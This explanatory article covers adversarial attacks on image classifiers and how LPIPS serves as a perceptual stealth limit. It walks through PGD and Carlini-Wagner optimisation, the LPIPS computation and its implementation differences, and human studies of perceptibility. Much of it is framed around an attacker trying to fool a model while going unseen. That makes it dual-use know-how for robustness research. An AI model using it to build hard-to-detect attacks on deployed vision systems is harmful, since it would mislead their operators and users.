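# LPIPS as a stealth objective in adversarial attacks on image models

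## Adversarial images and the usual limits on visible change

An adversarial attack on an image model alters a picture so that the model gives a wrong output. Usually the attacker also wants people not to notice the change. Nobody has an exact formula for what people notice, so the attack needs a computable measure that roughly tracks visibility. For years researchers mostly used pixel norms, which depend only on pixel values. A newer choice is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures the distance between two images using the internal activations of a neural network. An attacker can minimise or cap LPIPS while pushing the model towards a mistake.

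### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in image classifiers. They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change fooled a second network trained on a different subset of the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a photograph of a panda, which a classifier labels correctly, and an altered copy, which looks the same to the human eye but gets the wrong label.

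Definitions differ on whether the change has to be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed specifically to make a machine learning system err. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds that the altered input is similar to the original, for example under some distance metric. This section uses the broad definition because it separates the wrong output from the similarity between the images, and LPIPS measures only the similarity. Here, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The model under attack is the target model. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$, where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong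 label in advance.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, and how steeply. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the outputs. NIST calls everything between these two gray-box. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that a black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the resulting images against the real target.

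### The attack as an optimisation problem

Without a limit on how much the image may change, the attack is trivial, because the attacker could swap in another picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel value by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier.

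An attack therefore has to meet two demands at once, a wrong output and little visible change. Researchers write this in two ways, depending on which demand they fix and which they optimise. In the first, the attacker makes the model's error as large as possible within a limit:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x,\,x+\delta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the target model, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the adversarial loss (a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse), $D$ some distance between images and $\varepsilon$ the limit. In the second, the attacker looks for the smallest change that still produces a wrong label:

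$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x,\,x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y$$

*DeepFool* (2015) uses this second form, with a pixel norm for $D$. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $f(x+\delta)=t$, where $t$ is the attacker's chosen label. In both forms, $x+\delta$ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The first form gives an attack success rate at a fixed limit, which is the share of attacked images that the target model gets wrong. The second gives a distance for each image, which a researcher can average over a test set. Carlini and colleagues list versions of both as common measures of a model's robustness, and add that computing either exactly is usually intractable. Real attacks only approximate these measures, so when one fails, a better search might still find an adversarial example within the limit.

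Nothing in either formula fixes $D$. It is a slot, and LPIPS enters an attack by filling it.

### Pixel norms and the figure of 8/255

The usual occupants of that slot are two pixel norms. Suppose the perturbation has $n$ entries, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value in the image. An L-infinity limit restricts how much each value can change, but not how many values change.

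The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 1. Changing every value by 0.031 gives a larger L2, about 1.7, but a smaller L-infinity, 0.031. L2 also grows with image size. The same uniform change to a 224-by-224 image has an L2 of about 12. An L2 limit therefore means little without the image's resolution, whereas an L-infinity limit applies unchanged at any resolution.

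*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives 0.031 as the typical L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. This is 8/255, or eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale that ordinary digital images use for each colour value. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper gives 0.3, nearly ten times as much.

People can sometimes see changes that stay within a limit of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested models at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 and also studied how often people spot the altered images. People almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed stronger ones fairly regularly. A careful viewer may therefore catch an attack that succeeds at 8/255. Some attacks need much smaller changes. In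 one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a classifier for large photographs, err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people cannot see.

Researchers disagree about what the limit is for. Mądry and colleagues choose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they name better notions of similarity as a direction for future work. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview from 2018, treats the norm limit as a convenient game for basic research. On that view, $\varepsilon$ only has to be small enough that the picture keeps its true class, and human perception shouldn't be the main concern. Pixel norms track human vision imperfectly. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely shows, yet the change usually has a large norm. This mismatch is a minor problem if the second view is right, but a serious one for an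 attacker who wants to go unseen.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the first form of the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats two moves. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss and then, if the result has strayed outside the limit, brings it back to an allowed image. Mądry and colleagues write the update for L-infinity as

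$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),\,y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and $\Pi$ is the projection back inside the limit. Under L-infinity the projection is almost free: any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to exactly $\varepsilon$ away. Under L2 the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length fits.

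Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against such attacks, using seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, from a random starting point inside the limit. Seven steps of 2 could add up to 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit. The trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and fell further, to 45.8%, under twenty steps of PGD.

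Any such method could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar loss values. This is good evidence that PGD is reliable within an L-infinity limit. This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to other distances, for which the best step and the projection may be much harder to compute.

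### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner start from the second form, the smallest change that gives the wrong label. The condition $f(x+\delta)=t$ is awkward for gradient methods, so they replace it with a loss and add that loss to the distance:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot m_t(x+\delta)$$

The number $c$ sets how much misclassification counts against distance. The second ingredient, $m_t$, is the margin loss. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class before it turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the targeted margin loss is

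$$m_t(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class the attacker wants, so it is negative once the wanted class leads. The constant $\kappa$ sets the lead beyond which there is no further reward. At $\kappa=0$, there is no reward for extending the lead. A larger $\kappa$ produces images that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

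For untargeted attacks Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a similar margin with the correct label $y$ as the reference:

$$m(x') = \max_{i\ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

The attacker maximises this version of the margin. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is $6 - 9 = -3$, and the attack succeeds once the margin rises above zero.

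A margin loss works better here than cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally train on. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses on 1,000 test cases and found about a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. They attribute its poor result to its gradient, which is tiny around the original image and grows enormously on the way to an adversarial one (on average from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-1}$ in their measurements). A weight large enough to start the search is then far too large later on, and the search optimizes for misclassification while ignoring distance. The margin loss keeps the misclassification and distance terms in better proportion.

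Even so, $c$ needs tuning for each image. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that still works, using a form of binary search that raises $c$ after a failure and lowers it after a success. In their comparison of losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. Multiplying the adversarial loss by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the distance by $\lambda = 1/c$, and papers differ on which term they weight. Raising $\lambda$, like lowering $c$, puts more emphasis on keeping the perturbation small and less on making the attack succeed.

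The attack has no strict limit on distance, so it is hard to compare with PGD. Jordan and colleagues therefore impose a limit afterwards and reject any image that exceeds it.

### Why a formula has to stand in for the viewer

Twenty rounds of 10,000 steps produce 200,000 intermediate images for each finished one, too many for a person to check. A person's judgment that an image looks different also provides no gradient, so the attacker wouldn't know from it which pixel values to adjust or by how much. Checking only the finished images is still a burden at the scale of a benchmark, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* describes having people label every attack image as slow and expensive.

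Laidlaw and colleagues posit a true perceptual distance $d^*$, which measures how different two images appear to people, and a threshold below which people cannot tell the images apart. Because $d^*$ can't easily be computed or optimised against, they substitute LPIPS. *SoK* (2024), which analyses what attackers know, likewise finds no well-established mathematical framework for human-like perception of images. Carlini and Wagner had already acknowledged that no distance metric matches human judgement perfectly, and left the search for a good one to others.

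People judge the images after the attack has produced them. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, participants rate pictures one at a time on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", and they may never see the original of an altered picture. Other studies show both versions side by side and ask whether they differ. This is harder for the attacker, because a slight shift in colour can go unnoticed in a single photograph but stand out next to the original.

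### What stealth means

Stealth concerns a human viewer, who may compare the altered image with the original or only glance at the altered one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish indistinguishable perturbations from non-suspicious inputs. A perturbation is indistinguishable if a person cannot detect it even when comparing the altered image with the original. A non-suspicious input only has to look real, and there may be no original. They add that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how much time they have and whether they have any reason to look for differences. Perceptibility, the share of viewers who say that the original and the altered image differ, therefore depends on the viewers and the viewing conditions.

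Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that real attackers need indistinguishable changes. They looked for a product or service that could be attacked only that way and found no compelling case. People who pirate a pay-per-view boxing match crop or re-film the picture, and their audience doesn't mind. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. But they grant that a less visible change often helps, because the attacker can more easily deny the attack or keep using it for longer. Stealth is therefore a matter of degree, and a graded measure of visibility is more useful to an attacker than a yes-or-no test.

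An automatic detector can catch a change that viewers cannot see, because it can look for statistical traces that no person would notice. Whether it does depends partly on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who can collect examples from a fixed attack method may detect its output easily, but that Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors once they could adapt their attack to the defence. A small pixel norm or LPIPS distance is meant as evidence about what people see, and does not show whether an image would evade a detector.

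## How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS compares the activations of a network called the metric network. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) mostly used existing image classifiers for it, such as AlexNet and VGG, which were trained to label ImageNet photographs. LPIPS does not use the classifier's predicted labels to compute the distance. Human judgements of similarity affect the distance only through a set of weights on the activations.

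### From two images to one number

AlexNet and VGG are convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network covers the image with a grid of positions and computes a list of numbers at every position. The numbers are activations, and each slot in the list is a channel, which responds to one kind of visual pattern. AlexNet's first convolutional layer has 64 channels, so it produces a vector of 64 activations at each position. LPIPS turns these vectors into a distance in the following steps:

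1. Run the original and the altered image through the metric network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At every position, divide the channel vector by its length, so that the new vector has length one.
3. Subtract the altered image's vector from the original's at the same position.
4. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's learned weight.
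5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over all positions in the layer.
7. Add the averages of the layers.

Zhang and colleagues write this as a single equation. With $i$ for the row and $j$ for the column of a position, it reads

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat y^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $l$ runs over the layers, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of a layer's grid. The vector $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ contains the original image's activations at position $(i,j)$, scaled to length one, and $\hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}$ contains those of the altered image. The vector $w_l$ contains one weight per channel, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

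Dividing by $H_l W_l$ averages the distance over each layer's grid, which keeps the large grids from dominating the sum. VGG halves the grid's height and width from one measured layer to the next, so for a 64-by-64 image the first measured layer has 4,096 positions and the last has 16. Averaging also dilutes local changes. If the activations change at only one of 16 positions, the layer contributes a sixteenth of the distance at that position.

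The paper is slightly inconsistent about the last step. Its diagram caption describes an average over the layers, but its equation uses a sum, which is five times the average when there are five layers. torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, adapted from the code that Zhang's team released, uses the sum.

### A case with one position and two channels

Suppose a layer has a single position and two channels. The original image produces the activations (3, 4) and the altered image produces (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so after normalisation they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.2), and without weights the squared distance is

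$$(-0.2)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$$

With weights of 1 and 0.5, the difference becomes (−0.2, 0.1) and the squared distance falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

Now take another altered image, with activations (6, 8). This vector has length 10, so it normalises to (0.6, 0.8), the same as the original. The distance is 0 whatever the weights are, although both activations have doubled. Normalisation removes the magnitude of the response at each position and keeps only the proportions between the channels. In a real network, the doubled activations also feed the next layer, where they can change the proportions, so the total distance over all layers may still be above zero.

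For two vectors of length one, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In the example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.96, which again gives 0.08. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the unweighted form equivalent to cosine distance, though it is twice the usual cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$. The VGG code in torch-fidelity takes its activations after replacing negative values with zero, so the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees. The unweighted distance is then at most 2 per layer, or 10 over five layers.

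### The small constant in the normalisation

If every channel at a position is zero, dividing the vector by its length would mean dividing zero by zero. To prevent this, torch-fidelity adds $10^{-10}$ to the length before dividing. Two other ports of the code, IQA-PyTorch's *pyiqa.archs.lpips_arch* and PIQA, have the same default value.

The constant makes no practical difference to ordinary activations, but it is so small that LPIPS also scales very faint ones up to almost unit length. Activations of 0.000003 and 0.000004 become (0.6, 0.8), the same as activations of 3 and 4. An all-zero position stays at zero, so its squared distance from almost any position with nonzero activations is 1, however weak those activations are.

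Copies of the code don't all handle this the same way. A modified version on Hugging Face uses $10^{-5}$ and adds it twice, once under the square root and once to the resulting length. Normalizing a vector of length 0.001 then gives a length of about 0.3 instead of 1. Two programs with identical networks and weights can therefore return different distances, mainly for images with many faint activations.

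### Fitting the channel weights

The weights come from choices that people made between distorted images. Each person saw a reference patch $x$ and two distorted versions, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and picked the one closer to the reference. Zhang and colleagues compute the distances $d_0 = d(x,x_0)$ and $d_1 = d(x,x_1)$ and feed both into a small extra network, $G$, which has two layers of 32 units and a single output between 0 and 1. The output predicts how strongly people prefer $x_1$. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between prediction and choice:

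$$-h\log G(d_0,d_1) - (1-h)\log\left(1-G(d_0,d_1)\right)$$

Two people judged each training example, and the number $h$ is 1 if both chose $x_1$, 0 if both chose $x_0$, and 0.5 if they disagreed. When $h$ is 1, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. Training adjusts the channel weights and $G$, while the metric network stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues also tried a loss that pushed for the same gap between $d_0$ and $d_1$ in every example, but the learned network $G$ worked better.

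$G$ is discarded after training, and LPIPS returns only $d$. The loss rewards a correct choice between two distortions, and $G$ can compensate for any change in the overall scale of $d$. The loss therefore doesn't tie a particular value, such as 0.1, to the point at which people start to notice a difference. An attacker who wants a limit that keeps changes invisible has to set it using other evidence.

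After every training step, Zhang and colleagues set any negative weight to zero. They reason that a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the distance between two patches. A negative weight couldn't cause this in their equation, which squares the weight along with the difference, but it could in the code, where torch-fidelity squares the differences before multiplying by the weights. PIQA's documentation also puts the weight outside the squared error. A weight in the code therefore corresponds to $w^2$ in the equation. In the two-channel example, weights of 1 and 0.5 give 0.06 in the code and 0.05 in the equation. Both forms can express the same distances, but using the released weights directly in the published equation gives wrong values.

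Many of the weights end up at exactly zero. For AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues report the share of zeros in each layer, from which the number of channels that still count follows:

| AlexNet layer | Channels | Weights at zero | Channels that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 79.7% | 13 |
| 2 | 192 | 71.4% | 55 |
| 3 | 384 | 56.8% | 166 |
| 4 | 256 | 46.5% | 137 |
| 5 | 256 | 27.7% | 185 |
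| All | 1,152 | about half | 556 |

Four out of five channels in the first layer have zero weight, compared with just over a quarter in the last. A change that affects only a layer's zero-weight channels adds nothing to the distance at that layer, but it can still add to the distance at later layers, because they take input from all channels.

With VGG, LPIPS has 1,472 weights, one for each channel across layers of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. With either network, only about a thousand numbers are fitted to human judgements, and the rest of the distance comes from a network trained to classify photographs.

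### The lin, tune and scratch versions

Zhang and colleagues use the name LPIPS for three ways of training the measure. For *lin*, short for linear, they freeze the pretrained classifier and fit only the channel weights. For *tune*, they start from the same classifier but train all of its parameters. For *scratch*, they start from random parameters and train the whole network on the human judgements alone.

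In practice, LPIPS nearly always refers to the *lin* variant. The released package, documented on PyPI as *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, includes linear weights for AlexNet, VGG and the much smaller SqueezeNet. Researchers who want *tune* or *scratch* have to run separate training scripts.

Papers use different terms for learning the channel weights. The original paper calls this step *lin*. In *R-LPIPS*, which presents a variant of LPIPS meant to withstand attacks on the measure itself, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) write that Zhang and colleagues "tune" the metric at this step.

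### Versions that attack papers mix up

An LPIPS limit of 0.5 can mean quite different things in two attack papers, partly because the papers may use different networks to compute it. AlexNet is the default in the LPIPS package, whose developers describe it as the fastest and the best for measuring distances. For optimisation, where gradients flow back through the metric, they note that VGG is closer to earlier perceptual losses. An attacker both measures distances and optimises, so this advice doesn't settle the choice. The two networks have different channels and different fitted weights, and no formula converts distances from one to the other.

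The weights are optional. A single setting in the package switches them off, which gives every channel equal weight. Laidlaw and colleagues leave them out so that they don't need a dataset of human judgements to fit them. Fitted weights are also specific to the channels of one network, so leaving them out allows almost any convolutional classifier to serve as the metric network. That classifier can be the target model itself, which makes the attack self-bounded. If a separate network computes LPIPS, the attack is externally bounded.

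Laidlaw and colleagues also take a square root. They divide each layer's normalised activations by $\sqrt{H_l W_l}$, string all the layers together into one long vector $\phi(x)$, and define the distance as

$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Squaring this distance gives exactly the unweighted sum of Zhang and colleagues. On the two-channel example, the versions come out as follows:

| Version | Distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) |
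|---|---|
| Squared sum, unweighted | 0.08 |
| Squared sum, weights 1 and 0.5 in the equation | 0.05 |
| Squared sum, weights 1 and 0.5 in the code | 0.06 |
| Unsquared norm, unweighted (Laidlaw and colleagues) | 0.28 |

In their CIFAR-10 tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet as the metric network and set a limit of 0.5, which is 0.25 on the unweighted squared scale. If the change is spread evenly over five layers and all positions, this limit allows each channel vector to turn by about 13 degrees. Applying 0.5 to the squared sum by mistake would allow about 18 degrees. With fitted weights, there is no fixed conversion because the result depends on which channels the attack changes.

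Ghazanfari and colleagues define LPIPS as the squared, weighted sum, but they cite Laidlaw and colleagues for the claim that people can see a difference once LPIPS exceeds 0.5, a figure that applies to the unsquared, unweighted distance. If their measurements follow their own equation, the threshold is on the wrong scale. They also report that their variant of LPIPS stays far below 0.5 even when an attacker tries to raise it, but readers can infer little about visibility from this until someone works out the right threshold.

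### Input range and release number

The original LPIPS package expects colour values between −1 and 1, whereas attack code usually keeps them between 0 and 1. An attacker can easily forget to convert them and not notice, because the unconverted values also fall within the expected range. The network then measures the distance between washed-out versions of the two images, in which black has become mid-grey and all contrast, including that of the perturbation, has halved.

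Other libraries handle pixel ranges differently. IQA-PyTorch has a `normalize` setting, on by default, that converts pixel values from the 0-to-1 range. It does not scale channel vectors to length one. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* describes a setting with the same name that is off by default. The torch-fidelity code works from the 0-to-255 scale.

The code then shifts and rescales the three colour channels to match the ImageNet statistics used for the classifier. For red, on the −1-to-1 scale, it adds 0.030 and divides by 0.458. This is the usual ImageNet preprocessing, adapted to a different input range. If the target model needs the same preprocessing, the attacker should give LPIPS the image from before that step so that the image isn't rescaled twice.

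The distance also depends on the LPIPS version. According to IQA-PyTorch, version 0.0 had a normalisation bug. Version 0.1 is now the default, but the original package still offers 0.0, and its developers ask authors to state which version they used.

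## How well LPIPS and pixel norms match human judgement

An attacker who replaces a pixel norm with LPIPS has to run a second network and solve a harder optimisation problem. This is only worthwhile if LPIPS matches human perception more closely than the norm does. Several research groups have tested this by showing people images and recording what they notice. LPIPS matches human judgement better than pixel norms do on distortions that are easy to see. For the faint noise that attackers prefer, there is less evidence, and some of it favours pixel norms.

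### What pixel norms leave out

Take a 224-by-224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, and raise every value by 8/255. The picture becomes slightly brighter. Now start again from the original and move every value by 8/255, up or down at random. This time the picture becomes grainy. If no value runs into 0 or 1, both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 8/255 and the same L2 norm:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 12.2$$

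No other pixel norm would separate them either. The general form is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i}|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p=2$ gives L2 and ever larger values of $p$ approach L-infinity. The formula uses only the absolute size of each change. Flipping the signs or shuffling the changes around the picture leaves the result the same for every $p$, although signs and positions make the difference between a brighter photograph and a noisy one.

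Pixel norms also err in the opposite direction, giving large values to changes that people barely see. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples, both 32-by-32 photographs that have been slightly shifted and rotated. After the change, a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The altered pictures look much like the originals, but their L2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and their L-infinity distance is at least 0.87 out of 1. At this size, the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so an attack that respects the limit could not produce either picture, and a defence built around it doesn't cover them.

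### Images within a limit that people misread

Sharif and colleagues then tested whether a small norm guarantees that two images look alike. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to name the object or digit in 25 small pictures, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only the target model. A third group saw pictures that were about the same distance from the originals but altered to mislead people as well.

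They ran the test for L2, L-infinity and L0, which counts the changed pixels. For L0, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor while watching the model's output. For the other two norms, the team used gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs and steered them with SSIM (structural similarity), an older measure that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows. Pushing SSIM up kept the result close to the original in appearance, and pushing it down did the reverse. People named the pictures correctly this often:

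| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, the two kinds of altered picture are about equally far from the originals, but people read one kind far better than the other. The norm is therefore a poor indicator of which kind an attack has produced.

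The distances in the photograph tests are large, though. An L2 of 6 is more than three times what the 8/255 limit allows at this image size, and an L-infinity of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 value by trial because they had found no published bound, and concede that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. Their test is also a crude measure of stealth. Someone can see noise all over a picture of a frog and still call it a frog, so the 89% in the table doesn't mean the changes were invisible.

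SSIM worked well as a guide for the team, but they advise against simply replacing the norm with it. A slightly rotated picture of a horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original. Two pictures of different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

### The BAPPS judgements

The human choices used to fit LPIPS's weights come from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), which Zhang and colleagues built. It contains about 484,000 forced choices between two distorted patches, and people took about three seconds over each. The patches measure only 64 by 64 pixels, partly so that viewers attend to low-level differences rather than what the picture shows.

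The distortions come from three sources. Zhang and colleagues applied 20 "traditional" distortions (noise, blur, compression, colour changes, shifts and warps) and 308 combinations of them. They also trained 96 neural networks to repair damaged pictures and kept the flawed results. Finally, they collected the output of real programs that enlarge images, insert frames into video, sharpen blurred video or add colour to black-and-white pictures. They fitted the channel weights on the traditional and network-made distortions and reserved the real programs' output for testing.

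Five people judged each test example, and a metric earns the share of them that agrees with it. If four out of five prefer the left patch, a metric that also prefers it scores 0.8, and one that prefers the right patch scores 0.2. A coin flip averages 50%. The main scores, in per cent, are:

| Measure | Traditional | Network-made | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
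| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIMc | 61.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| LPIPS form, untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, all weights 1 | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet LPIPS (*lin*) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| VGG LPIPS (*lin*) | 76.0 | 82.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| Humans | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

FSIMc is a hand-designed measure from 2011 and the best of the older ones in the comparison. The last column averages the two distortion sets and the four real-program sets with equal weight.

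AlexNet LPIPS scores 6.6 points higher than L2 overall, while SSIM scores no higher than L2. The LPIPS lead is widest on traditional distortions, at 14 points, but this comparison favours LPIPS because its weights were fitted to judgements of the same types of distortion, though on different photographs. Without fitted weights, the lead on these distortions is still 10.7 points. On the real programs, which weren't used in the fitting, the lead shrinks to 5 points, and the weights contribute only 0.3 of those. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the trained classifier. An untrained network with the same formula and random parameters barely improves on L2.

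LPIPS's lead on traditional distortions probably comes partly from its tolerance of shifts and warps. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet scored only about as well as FSIMc on TID2013, an older dataset of whole images, but beat it by 9 points on the traditional distortions in BAPPS, even without fitted weights. They attribute the difference to the geometric distortions in BAPPS, which the older measures were not designed to handle. This tolerance is useful to an attacker who warps the image slightly, but of little use to one who only adds noise.

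### Why 73.9% is not a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues label the human score a ceiling in their main text, but their appendix shows that a metric could beat it. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer one patch and $1-p$ prefer the other. A randomly chosen person agrees with another randomly chosen person with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A metric that always picks the more popular patch scores $\max(p,\,1-p)$, which is at least as high as the human score. With a four-to-one split, the human score is $0.64+0.04=0.68$ and the metric scores 0.8.

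With five judges, the only possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. They give human scores of 100%, 68% and 52%, and best possible scores of 100%, 80% and 60%. Different mixtures of these splits can produce the average human score of 73.9%, with a best possible average between about 78% and 84%. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) estimate roughly 80% by simulation in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* AlexNet LPIPS, at 69.8%, could therefore improve by at least 8 points, about twice its gap to the human score.

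BAPPS has a second test that comes closer to measuring stealth. Zhang and colleagues showed people a reference patch for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, a distorted version for another second, then asked whether the two were the same. They collected three answers for each of 9,600 pairs. Metrics that did well on the forced-choice test also tended to do well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores.

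People called 72% of the distorted pairs in BAPPS different, so most of its distortions are plainly visible, whereas an attacker wants nearly everyone to answer "same". The dataset also contains no adversarial perturbations. None of its distortions were computed from a classifier's gradients, so the BAPPS scores don't establish how well LPIPS rates the patterns that gradient-based attacks produce.

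### A test on adversarial images

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same one-second test on adversarial images. They used seven attacks, each at three strengths, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Two limit a pixel norm. One changes the coefficients of JPEG compression, one warps the picture and one shifts its colours. The last two, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), limit LPIPS, computed with AlexNet.

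The study collected about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 image pairs. Some of the pairs were identical, and people called 4.1% of those different, which gives a rate of false alarms. The perceptibility of each attack was as follows:

| Attack and its three limits | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4, 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
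| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People who took one short look noticed about two in five changes made at 8/255, the usual L-infinity limit. This agrees with what Redgrave and Czajka found.

Laidlaw and colleagues then averaged the LPIPS distance over the pairs from each attack and compared these averages with the attacks' perceptibility. The correlation was $r=0.94$ for LPIPS with AlexNet and nearly as high with an ordinary ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate classifier. L2 had a lower correlation than every version of LPIPS they tried, including one with an untrained network. These results apply to their own form of LPIPS, with the square root and without fitted weights.

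The correlation is strong, but it is over 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. If everyone noticed an attack on half the photographs and nobody noticed it on the rest, while LPIPS was the same for all of them, the attack's average could still fall exactly on the trend line, even though LPIPS couldn't tell the two halves apart. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that LPIPS can rank single images, which matters to an attacker with only one photograph to alter.

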